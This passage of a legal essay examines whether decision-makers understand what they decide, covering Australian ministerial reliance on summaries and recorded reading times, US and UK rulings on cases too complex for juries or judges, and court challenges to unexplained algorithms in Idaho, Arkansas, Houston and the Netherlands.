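- A summary may be unsuitable for a substantive argument that loses its force when somebody shortens it. A legal argument in which each step depends on the one before is a likely example.
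- If the summary advises the minister to look at a particular document, he must take account of that advice and at least think about whether to read it.

The High Court has taken a narrow view of when a summary's loss of force matters. The judges did not treat Mr McQueen's plea for mercy as losing force because an official had paraphrased it. In a separate judgment, Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones said that differences of wording and emphasis, typing in place of handwriting, and some loss of tone or emotional impact do not show a failure to consider representations. They also put the burden on the person challenging the decision to identify what was missing and show that it was important.

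The limit about particular documents gives officials an awkward incentive to list documents without asking the minister to read them. A conscientious official who writes "please read the partner's letter" gives the minister another task and the applicant a possible ground of challenge, a risk the official could avoid by only listing the letter. In *McQueen*, officials noted in the submission where to find each representation but did not ask the minister to read any of them.

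According to the joint judgment, a statute may still require a minister, expressly or by implication, to read particular documents himself.

### Elapsed time as evidence

Ministers now sometimes record how long they spent on a file. The Federal Court of Australia's *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025) concerned a woman who came from New Zealand as an infant and later went to prison for kidnapping and other offences. A tribunal had given her visa back, and the minister used a special power to override that decision in the national interest. His brief was 414 pages, including a six-page submission and 17 pages of draft reasons. Below his signature he recorded 1 hour and 40 minutes for "considering submission and attachments". Her lawyer argued that nobody could have considered all that material in that time.

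The table compares this case with the earlier ones. The reading times are for somebody who reads every page at average speed.

| Decision | Pages | Time the minister spent | Time to read it all | Ruling on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrascalao and another man, 2016 | 700 | At most 43 minutes | 14.7 hours | Too short |
| Chetcuti, 2017 | About 130 | At most 11 minutes | 2.7 hours | Too short |
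| Chetcuti, 2019 | Over 160 | 1 hour | 3.4 hours | Not shown to be too short |
| Po'oi, 2024 | 414 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 8.7 hours | Not shown to be too short |

To get through Ms Po'oi's file in that time, the minister would have had to read 1,242 words a minute, faster than the upper end of the skimming range, about 950. Justice McElwaine nevertheless dismissed her case. He refused to compare the recorded time with a reasonable reading time, because that would require assumptions about how well the minister read and which pages mattered. He thought it would also lead the court towards remaking the decision instead of only checking that it was lawful. He took the note below the signature to mean that the minister had considered as much of the material as he thought necessary. A member of staff had also testified that the minister was meticulous about lists of attachments that weekend, and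 had put one case aside until he had the transcript of an audio file. Three Federal Court judges gave a further judgment in Ms Po'oi's litigation later in 2025.

The courts do not seem to apply a set reading speed. How much the minister had to read mattered more. In the 2019 *Chetcuti* appeal, the minister's lawyers expressly declined to argue that he could rely on the summary, apparently because his reasons contained many signs that he had read the documents. The judges in *Carrascalao* likewise expected the minister to have read at least what his reasons indicated he had read. A minister who states openly that he relied on a summary has less reading to account for. This favours honesty, but also officials who learn to draft cautious statements.

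Even under the *McQueen* rule, eleven minutes might well be too little time to decide a case. In 2017 the submission, decision page and draft reasons in Mr Chetcuti's case came to 19 pages, which would take about 24 minutes to read at average speed. A minister could have skimmed them in 11 minutes, but could hardly have weighed them.

Two rulings from 2026 make it even harder to challenge a minister's decision to override a tribunal by arguing about what the minister read, although neither dealt with how long the minister took. In *Fraser v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2026), in the Federal Court of Australia, a Canadian man argued that the minister had overlooked or misunderstood letters about his relationship with a friend's children. Justice Colvin, whose ruling the High Court had overturned in *McQueen*, found that the minister had done neither. He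 also held that the duty from *Plaintiff M1/2021* does not apply to this power, because the statute does not invite the person to make representations first. Overlooking relevant material would therefore not in itself make the decision unlawful. If the law does not say what a minister must read, a court cannot judge whether he spent enough time reading it.

*TPTN v Assistant Minister for Immigration* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia case, involved a man convicted of family violence. He had given the tribunal course certificates, letters from witnesses and a statement that he had not used drugs for four years. The department had these documents but did not give them to the assistant minister, who found that the man's problems with drugs and violence were unresolved. Justice Neskovcin upheld the decision. The assistant minister had openly said that he relied on the department's summary,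 and he did have the tribunal's finding that the man had recovered from drug dependency. The man had not argued that the summary was inaccurate or incomplete.

A recorded time is also only as reliable as the person who records it. When a minister cancelled Mr Chetcuti's visa in 2019, an official waited more than two hours after the signature to ask the minister's office how long he had taken. An adviser replied half an hour later that it was one hour in total. Researchers can sometimes get better data, such as the review times logged by electronic systems when judges approve warrants. Without a log, a stated time adds little to a statement that the minister considered everything. Elapsed time is weak evidence unless it was too short even to skim the file.

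### Summaries written by software

The joint judgment in *McQueen* quotes Lord Diplock's speech in *Bushell*, a British case about motorway plans and traffic forecasts. He said that ministers come and go but the department remains, and that the law treats the collective knowledge and expertise of its civil servants as the minister's own. From this the five judges concluded that a minister may rely on the department to sift, organise and summarise the material. They adopted a version of the institutional knowledge account, under which it is enough that the office understands the file. Civil servants prepared the summary in *McQueen*, and the judges did not have to decide what happens when software writes one.

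If a language model cut the 213 pages to 13 and no official read the originals, the department would have the documents, but none of its civil servants would know what was in them. Under Lord Diplock's principle, the minister would have no knowledge of the case beyond the summary. Chief Justice Black also had "a competent staff member" in mind when he described the help a minister could have.

The same ruling also supports the opposite view. The High Court requires the summary to be accurate and include everything essential, but does not specify who must write it. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones did not rely on attributed knowledge. They asked whether the important facts had reached the minister's mind, and an accurate summary from a machine could achieve that. Attribution also makes ministers responsible for their department's mistakes. If courts treat the software as one of the department's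 tools, a minister could not escape responsibility for an omission by blaming the software.

The safest course for a department is to have an official check the summary against the whole file. Somebody in the department then knows the case, and the minister has reason to believe the summary is accurate. But the check would use up the time the summary saved. If nobody checks, the decision may still be lawful when the summary happens to be complete. Researchers have begun to measure the error rates of such summaries.

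The person affected is well placed to find an omission because he knows what he wrote, but he can do so only if he sees the summary. He may not realise that software produced it. Under *McQueen*, he would also have to show that the missing point was important.

A decider who has no department cannot rely on attribution. Judge McNall, who used Copilot in the British tax case, had no civil servants whose knowledge the law could treat as his own.

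## Court rulings on questions too complex to decide

The person deciding a case can read the whole file and still not understand it. American courts debated this problem in the 1970s because the US Constitution often gives the decision to a jury of ordinary citizens. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", which mostly means claims for money. Judges sitting alone have traditionally decided other civil cases, such as requests for an order that someone stop doing something. As lawsuits between companies grew larger, some companies asked judges to hear their cases without a jury, arguing that no jury could follow the evidence.

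### The Japanese television case

In 1970 National Union Electric, a former American television maker, sued several Japanese manufacturers, and Zenith followed in 1974. Both companies alleged that the manufacturers had conspired for about 30 years, with almost 100 firms around the world, to sell televisions in the United States at artificially low prices and drive American producers out. In *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Elec. Indus. Co.* (1979), Judge Edward Becker of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reported that the parties had already produced over 20 million documents and had well over 100,000 pages of depositions (sworn pretrial testimony). Reading the depositions alone would take about 2,100 hours at average speed, slightly more than a working year. He expected the trial to last about a year.

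The two sides disagreed about how hard the jury's task would be. The defendants calculated that jurors might have to answer over 15,000 separate questions about the conspiracy for each type of product. The plaintiffs wanted to ask only whether the individual defendants had taken part in an unlawful conspiracy. The sides also disagreed about how to read a 1916 law against selling goods in America for much less than they cost in Japan. If the law required comparing only identical models, the jury would have to study the technical features of thousands of them. If it allowed comparing television sets with the same screen size and channels, the task was far simpler. So some of the difficulty came from an unsettled legal question, which a judge could answer before trial. Judge Becker thought the truth lay between the two accounts and refused to take the case away from the jury.

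The defendants appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeal court for Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states. In *In Re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980), two of the three judges set aside Becker's order. Chief Judge Seitz relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take away property without due process of law. Due process is meant partly to reduce the risk of wrong decisions, and a jury that does not understand the evidence cannot guard against them. Due process also requires the verdict to rest only on the evidence and the law, which is impossible if jurors do not understand them. Seitz therefore held that due process rules out a jury that cannot decide with "a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the legal rules". This is an intelligibility threshold, the least understanding that a court demands of a decider.

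This put the Fifth Amendment in conflict with the Seventh, and Seitz gave priority to the Fifth. He reasoned that American courts have long decided some cases fairly without juries, but that no court can do justice if whoever decides the case does not understand it. Becker had argued that juries can soften harsh laws by applying the community's values. Seitz answered that when jurors cannot work out what the law would normally require, their verdict is arbitrary rather than a softening of the law.

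Under the ruling, a judge measures complexity by three factors:

- the overall size of the case, including the length of the trial, the amount of evidence and the number of issues;
- the conceptual difficulty of the law and the facts, which shows in the amount of expert testimony and the length of the instructions to the jury;
- the difficulty of separating the issues, as when several disputes concern the same transaction.

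Size corresponds to volume, and conceptual difficulty to technical complexity. Separability matters because a decision-maker can often manage a large file by working through it in parts, but this works badly if each document bears on many disputes.

Seitz meant the exception to be rare. A judge must first try to simplify the case, for instance by splitting off some claims, and may try the case without a jury only if a jury would still be unable to decide it rationally. The judge must also record findings about each dimension of complexity. The Third Circuit sent the television case back to Becker to decide whether it was too complex.

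The court presumed that a judge could decide a case too complex for a jury. Seitz based this on the circumstances in which judges work, and did not claim that they are more intelligent or know more about technical subjects. A year-long trial is part of a judge's job, but it interrupts a juror's career and tends to keep the professionals who would best understand the case off the jury. A judge can question the experts and reopen the trial if he gets confused while deciding. He must also write down his findings, which makes it harder to skip an issue he did not follow. Seitz admitted that a case might be too complex even for a judge, but he put off saying what a court should do with such a case until one arose.

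Judge Gibbons dissented, with "a good deal less confidence" than usual. He agreed that the case was complex but blamed the courts' own rules, which let plaintiffs combine many claims against many defendants in one trial. He would have split the claims among separate juries. This would be inefficient, but the Bill of Rights protects values other than efficiency. He could not imagine a single claim that a judge could understand and a jury could not. He also feared that judges would be more likely to find a lawsuit too complex if they disliked the policy behind it, and that appeal courts would hardly ever correct them.

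Gibbons's remedy would have considerably reduced the volume of evidence. But Zenith's claim against even one manufacturer involved a worldwide conspiracy, so each jury would have had to hear much of the same evidence, and two juries could have reached opposite conclusions about it.

### The Ninth Circuit's refusal

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, had already rejected an exception to the right to a jury trial for complex cases in *In re U. S. Financial Securities Litigation* (1979). The case arose from the collapse of a property company whose reported assets had grown from about $339,000 in 1962 to over $310 million in 1971. The investors who sued said the company sold land to business partners at a price that included its expected future profit, lent them the money to pay, and reported the difference as earnings. The trial judge estimated that whoever decided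 the case would have to read over 100,000 pages and sit for two years, and he cancelled the jury without any party asking him.

Two of three appeal judges reversed him. They assumed, without deciding, that the parties had a right to a competent decider, but they did not believe that any case was too complex for a jury. They wrote that cases look most complex at the start and become simpler as parties settle and judges dismiss weak claims. Only six of the 20 lawsuits over U.S. Financial were still active. Lawyers have to explain accounting or aircraft design to a judge as well as to a jury, and a judge usually has no more training in these subjects than an average juror. The court can also allow summaries of long documents or appoint an expert to help the jury.

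The majority doubted that any court could clearly define which cases were too complex for a jury. It reasoned that if difficult accounts were enough to remove the right to a jury, most tax cases would lose it, and so might air crash cases that depended on the properties of metals. Judge Kilkenny, dissenting, predicted that a jury trial would produce "judicial chaos".

The Ninth Circuit had a good point about where to draw the line, since the Third Circuit listed factors to measure without saying how much is too much. But the Ninth Circuit had little evidence for its belief that no case is beyond a jury's understanding. It also relied on the trial judge's power to overturn an irrational verdict. Seitz answered that a judge can use this power only when the evidence could not reasonably support the verdict. If the evidence could support either side, a confused jury's guess will stand.

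The US Supreme Court declined to hear the U.S. Financial case in 1980 and has never adopted or clearly rejected a complexity exception to the right to a jury trial, which remains a minority view. The television case never reached a jury. Becker found the evidence too weak for a trial and ruled for the defendants, who finally won after the Supreme Court's *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) made such rulings easier to defend. The argument about juries meanwhile spread to patents and other technology disputes, according to *Juries in Complex Intellectual Property Cases* (1994). In *Markman v. Westview* (1996), the Supreme Court gave judges the job of interpreting the wording of patents, partly because it thought their training suited them to it. Juries kept the other questions.

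### Whether judges understand more than juries

Supporters of the exception often cite a computer industry lawsuit against IBM, in which the jury was still deadlocked after 19 days of deliberation. The foreman told the judge that a qualified jury would need someone who was a computer technician, a lawyer and an economist. Pope (1981), in *Non-jury Trial of Civil Litigation*, adds that judges have law clerks and transcripts. He also argues that even good lawyers can't explain everything to a jury, because some concepts have no simple form. A physics professor may be able to explain them to physics students but not to twelve-year-olds. This is plausible, but a judge with no scientific training may not understand such concepts either.

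The Ninth Circuit observed in 1979 that researchers had done little work on what jurors can understand, partly because American courts keep deliberations secret. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had studied the question indirectly in *The American Jury* (1966) by asking judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. The judges agreed with about 78% of the verdicts. Disagreement was no more common in the cases that judges considered difficult, which suggests that jurors did not often misunderstand the evidence. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found a similar rate of agreement in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), and little sign that complex evidence or law explained the disagreements. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod reached a similar result in *Trial Complexity* (1994), a study of 160 civil and criminal trials.

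These studies are evidence against the view that juries do much worse than judges as cases get harder. They do not show that either understands the hard cases, since a judge and a jury can make the same mistake. Most of the trials were far smaller than the television case, so the results are weak evidence about the rare lawsuits for which Seitz designed his exception.

Judges have trouble with some technical ideas. The US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a technique's error rate, among other things, before admitting scientific evidence. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues later surveyed 400 American state judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), and only about one in 20 showed a clear understanding of what an error rate means in this context. Officials who must judge a risk score also need to understand error rates.

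The better argument for judges is that they work under better conditions than juries. They can take more time, ask questions and reopen the evidence, and they must give reasons that an appeal court can check. A jury normally gives only its verdict, so nobody can tell whether it understood the case. Many officials are more like jurors than judges, because they have little time and cannot question whoever wrote the file.

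### Motorway forecasts at a local inquiry

British ministers faced a similar problem with motorways. The House of Lords' *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), which later gave the Australian judges in *McQueen* their principle about a department's collective knowledge, concerned two stretches of motorway near Birmingham. An inspector heard objections at a public inquiry that lasted 100 working days, and then reported to the minister. The department's case depended on forecasts of traffic in 1990. It produced them roughly as follows:

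1. It counted the traffic on existing roads.
2. It assumed that traffic on rural roads would grow at the same rate everywhere, apart from places where it foresaw exceptional changes.
3. It predicted that rate by extending the past growth in vehicle registrations along an S-shaped curve, which flattens as car ownership approaches its limit.
4. It used a computer to assign the predicted traffic to the roads in the network.
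5. It compared the result with what those roads could carry.

The assumptions about traffic growth came from a 1968 government manual called the Red Book. The department accepted that forecasts for individual roads could be wrong by 10% to 20%. A road predicted to carry 50,000 vehicles a day might therefore carry anywhere from 40,000 to 60,000, and that difference could determine whether the road was needed.

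The inspector let the objectors criticise the Red Book method and call their own experts, but refused to let them cross-examine the department's witnesses about it. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, upheld his refusal by four to one. Lord Diplock wrote that only an expert "in this esoteric subject" could form a useful judgment of the method, and he counted himself a layman. Because the department used the method to rank motorways across the whole country, an inspector who heard only the evidence brought to one local inquiry was badly placed to recommend changing it. Lord Diplock therefore treated the choice of method as government policy, for which ministers answered to Parliament.

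Lord Edmund-Davies dissented, writing that facts and expertise "do not become 'policy' merely because a Department of Government relies on them". Expert witnesses often answer questions about publications they did not write, and the inspector had called the department's traffic engineer thoroughly competent. Cross-examination might have made the inspector doubt the forecasts, and therefore the need for the roads.

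Later events partly supported the objectors. In 1975, before the minister had decided, the department replaced the Red Book method with one that predicted slower growth and recalculated its figures. The minister concluded that both roads were still needed and did not reopen the inquiry. An official committee under Sir George Leitch then criticised the department for relying on extending past trends.

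Lord Diplock was probably right that a local inspector should not rewrite a national forecasting method. But if local inquiries cannot test the method, somebody else should. A government review in 1978 accepted this and gave the task to a standing committee of advisers, which Leitch also chaired. Objectors gained no new right to take part. Hansard (1980), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that a minister refused Lord Avebury's request to let objectors challenge forecasting methods at inquiries.

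### Bazelon and Leventhal on reviewing science

American judges who review regulations cannot easily avoid technical methods. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeal court in Washington reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's order to reduce lead in petrol. Lead also reaches people through food, paint and water, so scientists could not say exactly how much harm came from petrol. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm. The court held, by five votes to four, that a significant risk of harm was enough, and upheld the order.

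Two judges in the majority disagreed about how courts should review such a decision. David Bazelon thought judges without technical training were dangerously unreliable reviewers of mathematical and scientific evidence, and he wanted them to concentrate on procedure. In his view, if judges made an agency disclose its data, answer its critics and explain its choices, scientists and the public could find the mistakes that a judge would miss.

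Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to check whether agencies' decisions were reasonable, and that judges could not do this by looking only at procedure. He said judges had to learn enough science to follow the agency's reasoning, though not enough to replace its judgment with their own. He preferred no judicial review to review in which judges only pretended to check the decision.

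Bazelon's approach works only if outside experts have the time and motive to read what the agency publishes. That was likely for lead in petrol, which affected a whole industry, but is less likely for one person's claim for benefits. An agency can also follow every step of the procedure and still reach a bad conclusion. Leventhal's approach deals with that risk but takes a great deal of a judge's time, and a judge who has learned a little science may be overconfident.

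The Supreme Court soon limited Bazelon's approach, ruling in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts generally may not make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. Judges still examine agencies' reasoning, as Leventhal wanted, but in *Baltimore Gas* (1983) the Court told them to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

### Red kites and missing knowledge

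Even a judge who is willing to learn can find that nobody knows the answer. German law forbids killing protected birds, including the red kite. Bundschuh (2019) explains in *Limits to judicial review in environmental law* that red kites do not avoid wind turbines, whose blades can move at up to 300 kilometres an hour. The authorities refused companies permits to build turbines near the birds' nests because the birds might collide with the turbines. Ecologists had no generally accepted method for assessing this risk at a particular site.

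German administrative courts had dealt with gaps in ecological knowledge by giving the authority its own power of assessment. They checked only whether its view was justifiable, according to Schröder, in *Auswirkungen ökologischer Erkenntnisdefizite auf die verwaltungsgerichtliche Kontrolle*. The constitution guarantees people access to a court against the state, so the companies complained that nobody had properly reviewed the refusals. They lost, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 23 October 2018* (2018) based the limit on review on the lack of ecological knowledge rather than on any special power of the authority. A court must first investigate as thoroughly as possible. If it reaches the limits of what ecologists know, it need not investigate further and may rely on the authority's assessment, provided that this is plausible.

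The two approaches can lead to the same result in a particular case, but they differ when knowledge improves. If ecologists later agree on a method, a court that follows the 2018 order has to use it, whereas an authority with its own power of assessment might keep its old view as long as that view was justifiable.

In the order, the court also told the legislature not to leave authorities and courts to decide such questions indefinitely without guidance when basic rights are at stake. In 2022 the German parliament added standard distances to the nature conservation law. A turbine within 500 metres of a red kite's nest now counts as a significantly higher risk to the birds there. This rule is easy to apply, but it will give the wrong result for some nests.

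### Five ways to deal with incomprehension

Deciders in these cases responded to matters they could not understand in five ways.

- They can transfer the case to another decider, as the Third Circuit would when a jury cannot cope.
- They can narrow the question. Gibbons would have split the television case into separate claims, and Bazelon would have had judges look mainly at procedure.
- They can defer to an expert body. The German court did so once science had run out, and *Bushell* left the forecasting method to the department.
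- They can let the burden of proof settle the matter, so that the side that had to prove something loses if it remains unclear. In *Ethyl*, the majority lowered what the agency had to prove, and the uncertainty counted against the manufacturers.
- They can refuse to decide. The deadlocked jury in the IBM case did this in effect, and the judge then ruled for IBM himself.

The Ninth Circuit and Leventhal chose none of these, because they believed that the decider could learn enough with help.

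### A benefit cut based on an unexplained score

Suppose an agency reduces a woman's disability benefit from £120 to £80 a week because software scored her at 42 and the full rate requires 50. She appeals to a judge. The agency's witness can confirm the score but cannot explain how the software produced it, and nobody else in court understands it either. The judge's response largely determines whether the woman or the agency bears the consequences.

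The judge could transfer the case to a tribunal that includes a statistician. This helps if the difficulty is only technical, but a statistician who sees only the number 42 can do little more with it than the judge. The public pays for the expert, and the claimant receives less money during the delay unless the agency keeps paying the old rate. If the transfer takes 26 weeks, she is £1,040 short. Even if she wins and receives arrears, she has had to live on the lower amount.

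The judge might narrow the question to whether the agency entered the claimant's details correctly. He can answer this competently and may find a mistake, such as a missing diagnosis. But if the formula itself gives too little weight to her illness, he will miss that error, which harms her and everyone else with the same illness. Narrowing the question could be harmless if some other body tested the formula, as the advisory committee was supposed to do for traffic forecasts after *Bushell*.

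Deferring to the agency has a similar effect, because the claimant loses if the agency is wrong to trust the software. The red kite order gives weak support for deferring here. The German court accepted the authority's view because nobody had the missing knowledge, whereas somebody may well be able to explain the score, or at least measure how often it is wrong. A judge who followed the order would have to ask for that evidence before deferring. An independent body that had tested the software on similar claimants would deserve more trust than the agency that bought it, but the claimant would still be harmed by any error the tests missed.

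The burden of proof can put the cost on either side. Suppose that the agency has made 1,000 such cuts, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, and that nobody can tell which. If the agency has to justify each cut and cannot, it must restore them all, including the correct ones:

900 × £40 = £36,000 a week in benefits that it does not owe

If the claimants have to show that their scores are wrong and cannot, the 100 people with wrong scores lose their money:

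100 × £40 = £4,000 a week in benefits that they should have received

On these totals, it looks cheaper to put the burden on the claimants, and it will be whenever fewer than half of the cuts are wrong. But the agency spreads its loss over all taxpayers, while each of the 100 claimants loses a third of her benefit. The agency also chose the software and, unlike the claimants, can reduce its own loss by switching to software it can explain. And without an explanation or a test, nobody would know that 100 cuts were wrong rather than 600. These are good reasons to put the burden on the agency, at least where people depend on the money.

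A judge who refuses to decide still favors one side. If the cut has already taken effect, it continues, and the claimant receives less money because the judge does not understand the score. If the agency must pay the old rate until the judge rules, it bears the cost for as long as he delays.

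## Court rulings on algorithms that officials could not explain

Several American courts have heard cases in which an algorithm, meaning a fixed series of steps for calculating a result, produced a figure that determined how much care a disabled person received or whether a teacher kept her job. The officials who applied the figure could not say why it was right.

### The Idaho budget tool

Around 2011, people with developmental disabilities in Idaho began to learn that the state had cut their home-care budgets, some by more than 30%. The money came from Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. Their lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, asked the state's health department how it had calculated the new budgets. The department refused to explain and called its method a trade secret, according to *AI in Government*, Eppink's testimony to a US Senate committee (2023). He sued, and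 within weeks a federal court ordered the department to hand over the method, which was a set of formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the spreadsheet worked. An assessor visited the person and filled in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing. She copied the answers into the spreadsheet, which started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, it took off money for her age and added some for her living situation:

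$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

Further adjustments then produced the final budget. A care manager checked whether the person's care plan fitted within that budget. If the person appealed, a hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget.

These officials could see the answers and the total, but they did not know why each answer was worth the amount it was. A department employee had used statistical software to predict each person's future spending from the assessments and past spending. Eppink's team questioned him and several of his colleagues under oath. They agreed that the budgets had dropped after the department re-ran its model, but none could explain why some had dropped so severely, and each named somebody else who might know. Eppink recalls in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a press report on the University of Michigan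 Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's website, that the people who handled appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. He was the claimants' lawyer, but the hearing officers did lack power over the budget, which supports part of his account.

Experts could understand the formulas, and Eppink's side paid three of them over $40,000 to do so. The department did not understand the formulas even on the institutional account of understanding, because nobody in the office knew what the claimants' experts later found out.

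The experts found that the tool was based on bad data. The department had begun with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, or impossible entries such as a budget of $24 million. The software ultimately used 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, with too few from one region. The department argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, as well as poor quality control.

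The department estimated that the tool gave an inadequate budget to between 10% and 15% of about 3,600 participants, or 360 to 540 people. The department had never checked how many budgets were too low. Before it abolished a step in which staff reconsidered budgets, staff had raised 62% of those they reviewed. Staff who examined a person's circumstances therefore often disagreed with the formula, though 62% is not the tool's overall error rate, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a second look.

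Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in breach of the constitutional right to due process. He gave the department 90 days to produce plans to:

- improve the tool and test it regularly;
- define "health and safety", the undefined standard that people had to meet to get a higher budget;
- let people use the assessor's scoring booklet at hearings, from which the department had barred it to protect the publisher's copyright;
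- make sure that each person had a suitable representative before any appeal.

The order did not require any official to understand the formulas. In that respect it resembles the warranted reliance account, under which regular testing can take the place of an explanation. But the department also had to tell people why their budgets had fallen, in enough detail for them to respond. An assessor can explain that a budget fell because the person can now dress himself. If it fell because the department changed its formula, somebody has to explain the change, and in 2012 nobody at the department could have done so.

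The claimants' win did not produce a working replacement. The department settled in 2016 and chose another assessment, but its publisher would not let claimants see the manual. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that backed the claimants, reports that a magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout "defies logic". In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. According to the group's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to put a fair system in place.

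### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid to pay for carers who help disabled people wash, dress and eat. For about 17 years, a state nurse assessed each person and used her professional judgment to set their weekly hours. In January 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm. According to Chief Justice Kemp (2017) in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the algorithm used the answers to a 286-question assessment to put each person in one of 23 tiers. The department had set the hours for each tier, from six to 81 a week. A nurse who thought someone was in the wrong tier could not move them.

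Seven people sued. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with everything he does, had been cut from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Peggy Sanders, who has heart failure, kidney disease and several other conditions, had been cut from 48 to 21. Together the seven lost 146 of their 342 weekly hours, or 43%. Louella Jones testified that after her cut she went without food because she could not prepare meals, and sat in soiled clothing. According to the plaintiffs' own court papers, the change reduced hours for 47% of recipients and raised them for 43%.

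The plaintiffs won because the department had not described its new rule to the public before adopting it, as Arkansas law required. Its notice, part of a 242-page packet, mentioned the merger of two programmes and a pay rise for carers. A letter to recipients said the programme was getting a new name and their services would stay the same. In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. In May 2018 the trial court barred the state from using the method for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* acknowledges.

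An agency can easily fix a notice problem without changing the algorithm. The department issued an emergency rule with the same method, and the trial judge held the department in contempt of court. The state's Supreme Court disagreed with the judge, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The department then adopted a permanent rule, the judge lifted his ban, and the appeal over the ban became moot, according to another Justia summary. The department could not easily go back to relying on nurses either, because a federal Medicaid official told the state that it could not let them use their discretion to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

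These rulings were about notice and did not decide whether the algorithm worked. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the algorithm reportedly contained errors, and small changes in the answers produced very different results.

Brant Fries, a public health professor who helped to design the assessment system, defended it in the press report on the University of Michigan site. He agreed that most people could not easily understand the algorithm but did not see this as a problem, saying, "My washing machine isn't simple." He argued that a more complex formula can capture people's needs in more detail, and that studies supported his formula. He had also advised Arkansas to phase in the cuts and let staff adjust the results, but said the state had not listened.

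Fries is right that people rely on many machines they cannot explain, but the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean. The Arkansas department could not judge its algorithm by looking at the number of hours, and the nurses, who were best placed to notice a bad result, could no longer correct it.

### Teacher scores in Houston

Houston's school district could not have explained its teachers' scores even if its staff had been willing to learn. From 2011 to 2015 it rated many teachers partly by a formula belonging to SAS, a private software company. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) sets out the basic idea. The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the average growth across the state. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate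 is:

index = (students' growth − state average growth) ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. If a teacher's students grew three points less than average, a standard error of 1.49 would give her an index of −2.01 and put her in the lowest group, while a standard error of 1.51 would give her −1.99 and put her in the group above. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, so she could lose her job because of this difference.

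SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would get, but could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score. It would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change everybody else's score.

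Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers in an earlier case who had lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court held that this was unfair. Smith thought the teachers were worse off in one respect, because states check the accuracy of drug laboratories and breathalysers but nobody checked the accuracy of teacher scores. The district protested that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith answered that the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". An agency that wants to use a formula to dismiss people therefore has to buy one that those people can check.

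Smith refused to dismiss the claim that teachers had no fair way to check their scores, which left it for a trial. He did not find that any score was wrong. He dismissed the claim that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The surviving claim therefore covered only whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. If a correctly calculated score was still a poor measure of how well somebody teaches, the court offered no remedy.

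The trial never took place. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. It also paid $237,000 of the union's legal fees, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports.

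### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

Dutch judges put the duty to disclose on the government from the start, whereas teachers in Houston had to sue to find out how little their district knew. Nitrogen from farms, traffic and factories damages protected habitats in the Netherlands. From 2015 a national programme let officials permit more of it near those habitats, in the expectation that other measures would reduce the total. Officials relied on AERIUS, government software that calculates how much nitrogen from a particular source will settle on each protected site. An official could see what an applicant had entered, such as the number of cows, and the amount of nitrogen AERIUS calculated, but the result also depended on choices, data and assumptions in the model that the official had not made and could not readily check.

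Environmental groups challenged Dutch permits for livestock farms. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, ruled that people cannot properly contest a partly automated decision if they cannot see the choices, data and assumptions behind it. The court required the responsible ministers to publish these in full, in good time and in an accessible form, without being asked. An ecologist who cannot program can still dispute a published assumption, but publication helps farmers and campaigners less if they cannot afford to hire an ecologist.

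The programme failed two years later for another reason. After a ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice, the Council of State held in 2019 that officials could not grant permits based on future improvements that were still uncertain. The judges could reach that conclusion by reading the policy, and it did not depend on whether the AERIUS calculations were correct.

### A letter that was not a decision

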